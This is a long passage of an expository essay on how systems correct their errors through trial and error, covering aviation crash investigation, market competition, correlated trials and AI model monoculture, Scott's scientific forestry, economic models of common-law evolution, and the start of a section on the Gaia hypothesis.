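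The two arguments are largely compatible. Wildavsky's depends on people being able to try again after a failure, and Bostrom's concerns cases in which they can't. These cases are hard to tell apart beforehand. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for civilisation to end, and Wildavsky's objection to anticipation is that preparing for all of them would be ruinously expensive. But the arithmetic above supports Bostrom's argument wherever there is good reason to think a risk is anywhere near 1 percent per trial.

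A defender of trial and error can reply that large disasters seldom come without warning. Small outbreaks of a disease may come before a pandemic, and small failures of a technology before a catastrophic one, so people can learn from the small failures and avoid the large one. This works if the small and large failures have the same cause and someone investigates the small ones and realises what they could lead to.

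Some dangers cannot be tested on a small scale first. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Bostrom used this as his first example of a human-made existential risk. A trial could not settle the question safely, so the physicists calculated whether such a reaction could sustain itself, and concluded that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it.

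### How aviation learns from crashes

Airlines cannot rely on selection either, because crashes are too rare. Seven of about 40 million flights in 2024 ended in fatal accidents, according to the International Air Transport Association. Suppose one aircraft design crashes on average once in a million flights and another crashes twice. After a million flights each, there is a 39 percent chance that the safer design will have crashed at least as often as the other, so a buyer who compared only crash counts could easily choose the more dangerous one.

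Investigators can learn far more from a single crash if they find its cause. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets. Engineers had not found the cause, but they suspected a fire and made dozens of changes that might prevent one. The Comets went back into service in March, and two weeks later another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

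Researchers at Farnborough in England built a water tank around the body of a Comet airliner and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as happens on every flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open. The metal had weakened much sooner than the designers expected, and wreckage from the sea off Elba had a crack that started at an opening in the cabin roof. The manufacturer redesigned the Comet, and other companies could protect their own jets against the same weakness before any of them crashed.

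Some warnings in aviation come from flights on which nobody died. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of such incidents to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons.

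These methods reduce the number of disasters needed to correct an error, sometimes to one and occasionally to none. They don't work if people find the cause but respond too slowly. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within weeks Boeing and the American regulator knew that a faulty sensor could cause the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. They told pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to rewrite the software while the planes kept flying. In December the regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

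## Why correction needs variety and independent trials

Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same faulty software, so when regulators lost confidence in it in March 2019, airlines had to ground all of them. Passengers could still fly on other kinds of aircraft. If every aircraft had shared the fault, nobody could have flown safely, and investigators would have had no better aircraft for comparison.

Markets also depend on such differences. Suppose every bakery in a city has the same kind of oven, which wastes a fifth of its fuel. The price of bread covers the wasted fuel, so no bakery closes, and customers pay for the waste without knowing it. Then one baker buys a better oven and sells cheaper bread. The other bakeries lose customers, which gives them a reason to find out what this baker is doing. This correction required someone to try a different oven, but nobody had to know that the old ones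 were wasteful. Once all the bakeries have copied the new oven, any waste that remains goes unnoticed again.

### Competition as discovery

Hayek's 1945 essay explained how prices help people use knowledge that others already have. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translated 1968 lecture, argues that competition also uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown. Hayek said that competition has to discover which things are scarce, and even which things are goods, whereas economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods. He thought competition between firms is useful only because its results are unpredictable, just as it would be absurd to hold a sporting contest if everyone knew the winner.

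On this view, disappointed expectations are part of how the process works. A baker who expects to sell 200 rye loaves and sells 40 has learned something that no survey of the neighbourhood had revealed. Competition also forces people whose income depends on the market to copy improvements, which Hayek considered a major reason they dislike competition. He warned that discovery stops if the majority can prevent a few people from experimenting. But as copying spreads a good method, it also removes the alternatives.

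Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition reveals facts in the cases that matter, since the investigator would have to know the facts beforehand. He thought experiments like Vernon Smith's, in which the experimenter does know the facts, were of little interest. He relied instead on comparing societies, and thought history showed that those using competition had clearly done better. But societies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

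### How many trials there really are

Firms that try different things may still fail for the same reason. If a thousand bakeries buy flour from one mill, a single contaminated batch can ruin the day's bread at all of them. Statisticians describe such links with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if two firms' results are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

Suppose *N* trials each have a result with variance σ², a measure of how widely results spread. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their total is *N*σ² for the trials themselves plus *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ² for the links between them. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of their average:

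σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*

The average of *n* independent trials has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent trials:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) credits the denominator, which statisticians call the design effect, to Leslie Kish's work of 1965.

| Correlation between units | 10 units | 1,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
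|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When units have a correlation of *r* with one another, their effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand units count as about ten independent ones, and so do a million.

This number measures how much we can learn from the average result, not the chance that every unit fails at once, which depends on how the units are linked. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they form ten independent groups of 100 firms that succeed or fail together, the average correlation is just under 0.1, and the chance that all thousand fail is one in ten billion. Now suppose that the firms usually succeed or fail independently, but in one year out of ten they all share the same fate. The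 correlation is again 0.1, but the chance that all of them fail in a given year is one in 100.

### A forest made to fit its tables

Scott's best-known example of lost variety is scientific forestry, which German officials developed between about 1765 and 1800, mainly in Prussia and Saxony. Wood was running short, and rulers wanted a steady income from their forests. Peasants also got food, animal feed, firewood and medicines from the forests, but the officials were interested in the timber they could sell each year.

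To estimate how much wood a forest held, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could subtract the leftovers to find how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the yield of whole forests.

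Foresters then made real forests more like the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They favoured Norway spruce, which was hardy, fast-growing and valuable. An inexperienced crew could look after such a forest by following a few written rules, and in principle the chief forester could monitor its condition from an office.

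The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, reversed the decline in the wood supply and made so much money that few foresters wanted to return to mixed planting. Forestry schools in other countries taught the German method. But many spruce stands grew much less well in the second generation, and timber production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations.

Scott attributes most of the damage to the forest's simplicity. Clearing underbrush and dead wood had removed much of the habitat of the insects, birds and mammals that helped build the soil. The first spruces had grown well partly by using up nutrients left by the old mixed forest. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms could fell whole stands of the same age. In a mixed forest, a disease that kills the oaks may spare the lindens. Scott compares a mixed forest to a fleet of ships with many different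 designs, sent out by a merchant who doesn't know what weather to expect.

Foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nesting boxes, reintroducing spiders and raising ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after. The results were mixed, and the foresters still planted only one species.

The case supports the claim that imposed legibility can damage a system's ability to correct itself. But the harm came from replanting the forest to suit the tables, not from Beckmann's nails. The tables gave little warning because they covered timber but not soil.

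The example is limited as evidence about societies, and Scott himself uses it as a metaphor. Overcutting had already badly degraded many of the old forests, so they had not been correcting themselves well under human use. Officials and timber merchants both wanted uniform wood, so private owners might have planted the same spruces. The plan was also never fully carried out, because local people kept grazing animals and taking firewood. Uniform stands were also useful for learning, because foresters could test a fertiliser on trees that differed in little else.

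The commentary *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes Scott as an anti-authoritarian who preferred local knowledge and wanted people who will live under a policy to help design it. He did not oppose science or measurement in general. According to the introduction to Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, he tried hard to distance himself from Mises and Hayek, although his examples support their case against central planning.

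### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A single shock can then harm all of them at once, as a new pest can destroy a region's only crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than what each decision-maker would otherwise use.

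In an example with invented numbers, two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's recruiter picks out this applicant 80 percent of the time, and an algorithm does so 90 percent of the time. The recruiters' mistakes are independent of each other and of the algorithm's. The firms choose in random order.

| Who screens the applicants | First firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Second firm's chance | Chance that either does |
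|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| First uses the algorithm, second a recruiter | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm to choose repeats any mistake the first made, and both end up worse off than if they had kept their recruiters.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar problem with real CVs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since models can also agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument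 that applicants may benefit from monoculture on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers have more choice.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Using different models restores variety only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent that random choice would produce. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

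Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer language models. They tested the models as judges that pick the better of two answers, a job developers give them when training other models. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges.

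Pairs of one leading model and one small model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading judges reached the right majority verdict 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed group of eleven. Independence helps only if the judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues also found that when mistakes were concentrated in one group of judges, majority verdicts could get worse even as the measured correlation fell.

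Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher error correlation, 0.77, when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If an event with a 20 percent chance happens, every good forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors will be in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

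*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more general objection, which is that models may agree because the questions are hard, just as two students can both fail a very hard exam question without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard and the method attributes the resulting agreement to difficulty, so monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest.

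Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment, using the small models to estimate difficulty. The correlation among leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This suggests that difficulty does not explain most of the correlation, though the questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for leading models. Whatever the cause, firms that rely on these models will often be wrong on the same questions. The remedy does depend on the cause, since switching to a different model may avoid a blind spot but won't help with a question that is hard for every model.

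### Whether AI favours central control

AI could also reduce the number of independent decisions by making central control more profitable. Hayek's case against central planning was that local knowledge cannot reach the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case because it can turn what a shopkeeper or technician knows into data that a head office can copy, and can process far more of that data than any group of managers could.

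They model a company with *N* local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. The head office can process information about *K* of them. Coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of extra effort or investment by λ, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could produce without the head office. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

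With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, if a head office can process only ten cafés, coordination must make investment 12 times as valuable for central ownership to be better. If AI lets the head office process all 100, coordination has to make investment just over 20 percent more valuable. These thresholds apply only if the managers' knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model.

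Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that moved in this direction long before current AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent, though information technology was only one of several possible causes.

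They also say some decisions may stay local, because AI may handle rare situations badly, people nearby can react faster in turbulent times, and the law may require a human decision. They expect such cases to make up less of the economy as AI improves. But their model compares how much the cafés produce under each arrangement, and leaves out the risk that the head office makes the same mistake in all 100 at once.

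### Knowledge that comes from trying

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies that much of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people compete and trade. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research had consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita went ahead because he had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. By this account, the product partly created the demand, so no earlier data could have contained it.

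People can also collect information without seeing how it is useful. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, gives the example of a developer who knows that a program keeps deleted data for 72 hours but doesn't recognise this as a privacy issue.

The Walkman is weaker evidence against central decisions than it first appears, because Morita overruled much of his own company and an AI system might also have noticed the stereos on the beach. A large chain can also experiment by trying different products in different shops, but one head office decides which experiments to allow and what counts as success. If Morita had been wrong, other companies could still have tried something else.

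Cosmos Institute's other argument holds however well AI can predict. An entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses their own capital, while a society that replaces its price system with a central AI makes a single bet that it may be unable to reverse. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't propose such a replacement, but the same reasoning applies, on a smaller scale, to an industry that shrinks to one or two companies.

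### Different units and local failures

Separate ownership doesn't guarantee separate trials. If a thousand independent shopkeepers all ask the same AI model what to stock, they may in effect be making one decision. A chain that lets its branch managers experiment may be running more trials than they are. Variety doesn't guarantee stability either, since bubbles formed even in markets with six different AI models.

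Firms that differ can also bring one another down through loans and contracts. Suppose each failing firm causes *m* others to fail on average. If *m* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) failures, including the first. That is two failures if *m* is 0.5 and ten if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, the failures can spread until few firms are left.

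Decentralisation therefore helps an economy correct its errors only if its units differ in ways that affect their mistakes, and if most of the others survive when one fails. A regulator who counted only firms and AI suppliers could miss that either condition had been lost, because firms can come to share mistakes and debts while their number stays the same.

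## Does litigation improve the common law?

If judges in one American state adopt a bad legal rule, judges in the other states don't have to follow them. The common law therefore lets states try different rules at the same time, which a uniform system doesn't. But a court that makes a bad rule doesn't go out of business, as a bakery might. The rule stays until someone it harms goes to court and a judge changes it. Since the 1970s economists have asked whether this happens often enough to improve the law, and whether judges have to understand what they are doing for it to work.

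### Precedent and settlement

Suppose sparks from a railway engine burn a farmer's wheat, and the farmer sues. Most disputes like this are settled, meaning the railway pays some money and the farmer drops the case. If they go to trial instead, the loser may appeal. The appeal judges usually explain their decision in a published opinion, which sets a precedent that lower courts in the same state must follow in similar cases.

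Later appeal judges can overrule a precedent, but more often they distinguish it, keeping the old rule and holding that the new case differs in a way that matters. If a court has made railways pay for crop fires, a later court might excuse a railway because the farmer had stacked the wheat beside the track. Judges can't overrule or distinguish a precedent until a suitable dispute reaches them. Miceli (2008) notes in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* that a case that settles leaves the law as it was.

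Economists usually take the efficient rule as the target. The standard example is the test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, imagines a $100 precaution against a one-in-four chance of an accident that would cost the victim $500. The expected harm is $125, so someone who skips the precaution is negligent and must pay for the accident. If the accident would cost only $300, the expected harm is $75 and the precaution isn't worth taking. Under Hand's test, people who care only about their own costs will take the precaution in the first case and skip it in the second.

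Not everyone accepts this target. *Crafting Social Rules* notes that some scholars would judge the law by how stable it keeps people's expectations.

### Posner's hypothesis

In 1973 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the common law tends towards efficient rules because judges pursue efficiency. He reasoned that judges can do little to change how society divides its wealth, so "they might as well concentrate on increasing its size". He supported the claim by arguing that one legal doctrine after another was efficient.

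*Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) describes the weaknesses of this argument. Whether a doctrine is efficient often depends on costs that nobody has measured, and economists don't like to explain behaviour by saying that people have a taste for it. Rubin also reports Peter Aranson's objection that a judge who tried to calculate the efficient rule would face the same impossible task as a central planner.

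Judges may also adopt an efficient rule for reasons other than efficiency. The historian Morton Horwitz argued that American judges replaced strict liability with negligence in the nineteenth century to help industry. Under strict liability a railway pays for every accident it causes, but under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Miceli accepts that judges may have adopted negligence to subsidise business, but suggests that it has survived because it is efficient. That would require some process that preserves efficient rules whatever judges intend.

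### Why bad rules might reach court more often

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each proposed such a process. Both began with the choice between settlement and trial. Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, gives the standard condition for a trial:

(*P*<sub>p</sub> − *P*<sub>d</sub>) × *J* > *C*

Here *P*<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *P*<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *J* is the sum at stake, and *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial. Suppose the farmer thinks he has a 70 percent chance of winning, the railway thinks he has a 50 percent chance, and a trial costs $15,000. If the fire did $50,000 of damage, the left side is $10,000 and they will settle. If it did $100,000 of damage, the left side is $20,000 and they will go to trial.

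Priest argued that inefficient rules lead to more trials because they raise the sums at stake. If railways could prevent fires cheaply but don't have to pay for the damage, they may not prevent them, and the fires will be worse. More of the disputes will then be worth taking to trial, which gives judges more chances to replace the rule.

Rubin's version works even if both sides agree about the odds, as long as they expect similar disputes in future. In an example with invented numbers, an insurer of farmland would save $100,000 in future cases if the court made railways liable, and the railway would lose $60,000. Each side sees a 50 percent chance that a trial would change the rule, and each would spend $7,500 on it. The insurer won't settle for less than $42,500 and the railway won't pay more than $37,500, so they go to trial. They can't agree on a better rule between themselves, because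 the insurer also deals with other railways and the railway with other insurers.

Once railways are liable, a challenge is worth only $22,500 to the railway, and the insurer would pay up to $57,500 to avoid one. So they settle, and the efficient rule stays. Neither has to know or care which rule is better for society, but both must know what the rule says and what it costs them.

### Judges who toss a coin

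Cooter and Kornhauser (1980), in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*, worked out where this process leads if judges favour neither kind of rule. In Miceli's simpler version, every rule is either good (efficient) or bad, and a judge who reopens one tosses a coin to decide which it will be from then on. Suppose that courts reopen a fraction *a* of the good rules and a fraction *b* of the bad ones each year. If *x* is the share of rules that are good this year, next year's share is

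*x*′ = *x*(1 − *a*/2) + (1 − *x*)*b*/2.

The first term is the good rules that stay good, and the second is the bad rules that judges replace. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, because next year's rules depend only on this year's. The share stops changing when judges spoil as many rules as they repair, so that *xa*/2 = (1 − *x*)*b*/2. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

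If courts reopen bad rules twice as often as good ones and decide each reopened rule by a coin flip, two-thirds of the rules are good in the long run. For example, with 600 good rules and 300 bad ones, courts that reopen 10 percent of the good rules and 20 percent of the bad ones each year reopen 60 of each. On average, 30 good rules become bad and 30 bad rules become good, so the totals stay the same. Bad rules disappear only if courts never reopen a good one.

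Courts can overturn any rule, including a good one. At these rates, a good rule lasts 20 years on average and a bad one 10. If all 900 rules were bad initially, 37 percent would be good after five years and 64 percent after twenty. If courts reopened rules a tenth as often, the share of good rules would take about 46 years to get halfway to its long-run level.

Real judges do have preferences. If a judge who reopens a rule picks the good version with probability *q*, the long-run share of good rules is *bq* / (*bq* + *a*(1 − *q*)). If bad rules still reach court twice as often as good ones, that share is 2*q* / (1 + *q*).

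| Chance that a judge picks the good rule | Share of good rules in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% |

So judges who prefer bad rules by two to one cancel out the whole effect of litigation. Respect for precedent doesn't change the long-run share of good rules. If judges keep the existing rule in half the cases whatever its merits, they replace good rules with bad ones, and bad rules with good ones, half as fast. Slower change can still be useful, and Miceli (2009) argues in *Legal Change* that binding precedent is valuable because it restrains biased judges.

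### Bad rules that nobody challenges

The coin-tossing result depends on bad rules reaching court more often than good ones. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, argued that the opposite could happen. In Rubin's model, a failed challenge leaves the law unchanged, whereas Landes and Posner assumed that every decision slightly strengthens the rule it applies.

Suppose that a decision for the efficient outcome would save the two sides $50,000 between them in future disputes, and that the opposite decision would cost them $50,000. If the chance of the efficient outcome is *p*, they can expect a trial to save them $50,000 × (2*p* − 1). When precedents already favour efficiency and *p* is 0.8, they can expect to save $30,000, which may justify the cost of a trial. When *p* is 0.2, they can expect to lose $30,000, so they settle. Good rules therefore get stronger, while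 bad ones go unlitigated and people keep obeying them. Priest's argument is weaker still, because if a bad rule brings more cases to court, judges who follow precedent will apply it more often and entrench it.

Landes and Posner doubted that bad rules would stay dormant. Their model assumes that both sides agree about the odds of winning, but lawyers find it harder to predict how a court will apply an old decision than a recent one. As a precedent ages, lawyers disagree more about it and trials resume.

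Landes and Posner also pointed out that people can sometimes contract around a bad rule. If a laboratory loses a photographer's film, a court might make it pay for the photographer's entire trip to Africa, which would raise the price of developing everyone's pictures. The laboratory can avoid this by limiting its liability in advance, and a photographer with valuable film can pay extra for special care. The rule then burdens people only with writing the clause. A driver and a pedestrian cannot bargain before they collide, so Landes and Posner expected contract and commercial law to be more efficient than accident law.

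Their overall conclusion was that earlier writers had overstated the tendency towards efficiency, which left Posner's own hypothesis without a mechanism.

### Railways and one-time litigants

A railway faces accidents at its crossings every year, but a driver hit by a train will probably never sue a railway again. A favourable precedent is therefore worth much more to the railway, so it will spend more on the case and is more likely to win. Landes and Posner predicted that the rules on railway crossings would be less efficient than those on collisions between ships, where the owners have similar stakes. Companies that are often in court can also choose their cases. According to *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), they may refuse to settle a case that a one-time litigant would settle.

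The economist Jack Hirshleifer went further, arguing that the law could come to favour whichever side is easier to organise, regardless of efficiency. Large companies don't always have that advantage. Rubin and Martin Bailey later argued that accident victims' lawyers had shaped modern American accident law.

Organisation can also make the sides more equal. Trade associations and groups such as the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, support test cases for people who could not afford to fight for a precedent alone.

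Hylton offers a more innocent explanation for a run of victories by railways. A railway usually knows whether it was careful, while the injured person often doesn't, so the railway settles when it was careless and otherwise goes to trial and wins. The precedents then come mostly from careful railways, whose private knowledge of good practice becomes part of the law. A list of who won doesn't show whether the victories came from this process or from money, and Hylton doesn't claim that the process leads steadily to efficient rules.

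### Cases the courts never see

In 1992 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield raised a problem that would remain even if every litigant had equal resources and every judge wanted efficient rules. A legal rule affects what people do, and so it affects which disputes arise. Suppose judges impose a rule on ferry operators that is too harsh for small ferries, and those ferries close. Judges who reconsider the rule years later will hear only from operators that could afford to obey it, because the closed ferries no longer give rise to lawsuits. In *The Quality of Law* (2006), Hadfield contrasts this biased sample with a legislature's ability to investigate everyone a rule affects.

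Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, agrees that judges see a biased sample but thinks the bias is useful in contract law because it helps clarify the law where it is causing trouble. People go to court over points on which the law is unclear, because each side can believe it will win. If the first ruling settles the point, similar disputes end without a trial, and people can write their contracts accordingly.

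This answers a different complaint from Hadfield's, since a clear rule can still be a bad one. It works better for contracts than it would for the ferries, because people who dislike a clear contract rule can often agree to different terms.

### Two biased judges and a dog

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, asked whether the law can improve even if judges are biased. In their model, an unleashed dog bites a man. The dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place each range from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. The owner should have used a leash if they add up to at least 1, so a gentle dog needs one in a packed playground but a fierce dog doesn't need one in an empty forest.

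Suppose the first case raises only the question of aggressiveness, and a judge who sympathises with dog owners holds them liable only if their dogs score above 0.8. Later, a case about location comes before a judge who sympathises with victims and would have drawn the line at 0.2. The second judge has to respect the precedent but can distinguish it by adding location to the rule. This judge's best choice is to make owners of dogs below 0.8 liable where crowdedness is above 0.36, and owners of fiercer dogs liable where it is above 0.04.

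| Rule | Owners wrongly excused | Owners wrongly held liable | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness only, from the judge who favours owners | 32% | 2% | 34% |
| Location added by the judge who favours victims | 1.4% | 21.8% | 23.1% |

The law is still biased, now against owners, but it makes about a third fewer mistakes because it now depends on a relevant fact. Gennaioli and Shleifer call their general result the Cardozo Theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". They prove that distinguishing precedents improves the law on average, however biased the judges are, as long as distinguishing takes little effort. Some disagreement even helps, because judges who are happy with a rule may not bother to refine it.

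The law reaches the fully efficient rule only under much stricter conditions. Every judge must be unbiased, refining the law must take little effort, and both kinds of mistake must be equally harmful. Early decisions also affect where the law ends up. If the original line had been at 0.5, the same victim-friendly judge would have ended with a mistake rate of 17 percent instead of 23 percent.

The result also depends on judges disliking mistakes even when the mistakes favour the side they prefer. A judge who cared only about helping owners could use location to excuse every owner, which would be wrong half the time. Because the improvement comes from new facts, judges who merely overrule one another's decisions make the law less predictable without making it better.

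### A rule that did not settle

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) later tested the hypothesis in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* by following real decisions on the economic loss rule. The rule limits lawsuits in tort, the branch of law that covers accidents and other wrongs. If a builder installs windows so badly that they let in rain, the owner can't sue in tort for the cost of new windows. The owner can sue in tort if the rain ruins the furniture, and can always sue for breach of any contract that covers the windows. The rule is probably efficient in the building trade, because owners and builders can usually decide in a contract who bears such losses.

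Niblett and colleagues read the opinions in 461 disputes about the rule in American state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005, and recorded whether the judges applied it or made an exception. Most states accept some exceptions, such as fraud. The researchers called an exception idiosyncratic if other courts had rejected it in similar cases. For example, Colorado's courts let owners sue builders in tort, but Utah's do not.

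If the law was moving towards a strict rule, all exceptions should have become rarer. If it was moving towards a rule with a few sensible exceptions, the idiosyncratic ones should have gradually disappeared. Judges made exceptions in 171 cases, 57 of them idiosyncratic. The share of cases with an exception fell until the early 1990s and then rose again. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10 percent of cases by the mid-1990s and then became more common. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law was converging.

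The states also differed widely, even those with the most cases.

| State | Cases | Cases with an exception |
|---|---|---|
| California | 34 | 53% |
| Florida | 47 | 40% |
| Ohio | 32 | 38% |
| Illinois | 56 | 32% |
| New York | 44 | 16% |

Exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida, Illinois and New York. The researchers could not explain the differences between states with region, economic growth, the way states choose judges, or the judges' politics. Construction had not changed much over the period, and there was no obvious reason why the best rule for Colorado should be wrong for Utah.

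This evidence covers one rule in one industry, and the late rise in idiosyncratic exceptions is only just statistically significant. Niblett and colleagues also acknowledge that the facts of each case may have justified decisions that look inconsistent from outside. But they note that judges dissented in 19 percent of the cases with idiosyncratic exceptions, compared with 9 percent of those with widely accepted ones. If the facts had clearly justified the unusual decisions, fewer judges should have dissented.

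The coin-tossing model also predicts that bad rules will persist, so their survival doesn't refute it. But it predicts that the share of good decisions will approach a steady level, not rise for twenty years and then fall. More encouragingly, courts made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions after their first ten cases on the rule, so litigation may have taught them something, though not enough to bring the states into agreement.

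### Why judges explain themselves

Much of the correction in these accounts depends on appeal judges writing opinions, which they would have no reason to do if they decided cases by tossing coins. The judge who added location to the dog-bite rule had to know that the earlier decision depended on the dog's aggressiveness. Lawyers also have to read a rule before they can advise a client whether to challenge it, so even the simplest version of Rubin's argument needs people who understand individual rules, though not the whole law.

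In *Law as a Discovery Procedure*, Christainsen describes a view of law that resembles Hayek's account of prices. In this view, judges draw on knowledge scattered among millions of people and stored in customs and precedents. But while a buyer can't tell from a price alone what caused it, a later judge can read the reasons given in an opinion and find them mistaken.

Companies often hire a private arbitrator to decide a dispute, and the arbitrator usually doesn't create precedents. Landes and Posner explain that an arbitrator who wrote a careful opinion would be helping strangers and rival arbitrators for free, and might lose business, since clear rules prevent disputes. Arbitration can settle a dispute well, but it does little to improve the rule for anyone else. In Hadfield's model of how courts learn, the evidence and arguments that litigants pay for build up into shared knowledge, and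 how fast this happens depends on whether courts write and publish their decisions.

Published reasons let judges catch some mistakes quickly. In 1995 a Florida court applied the economic loss rule to home buyers who said they had been misled about defects in their house, although most courts make an exception for fraud. Another Florida decision overruled that one the following year. But published reasons don't guarantee agreement. Many of the judges who made idiosyncratic exceptions to the economic loss rule adopted arguments that other courts had already considered and rejected.

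## Does the biosphere regulate itself?

Judges improve the law partly by reading earlier judges' reasons, but if microbes and plants keep the Earth habitable, they do it without understanding the whole system, its rules or its signals. That would support the counterargument more directly than any other case.

When the Earth was young, the Sun gave off about 30 percent less light than it does now. With today's atmosphere, the early oceans would have frozen, yet rocks show that the planet has had liquid water for most of its history. To explain this, the English scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (1974) that living things took control of the planet's environment soon after life began and have kept it suitable for themselves ever since. They called this the Gaia hypothesis, after the Greek goddess of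 the Earth.

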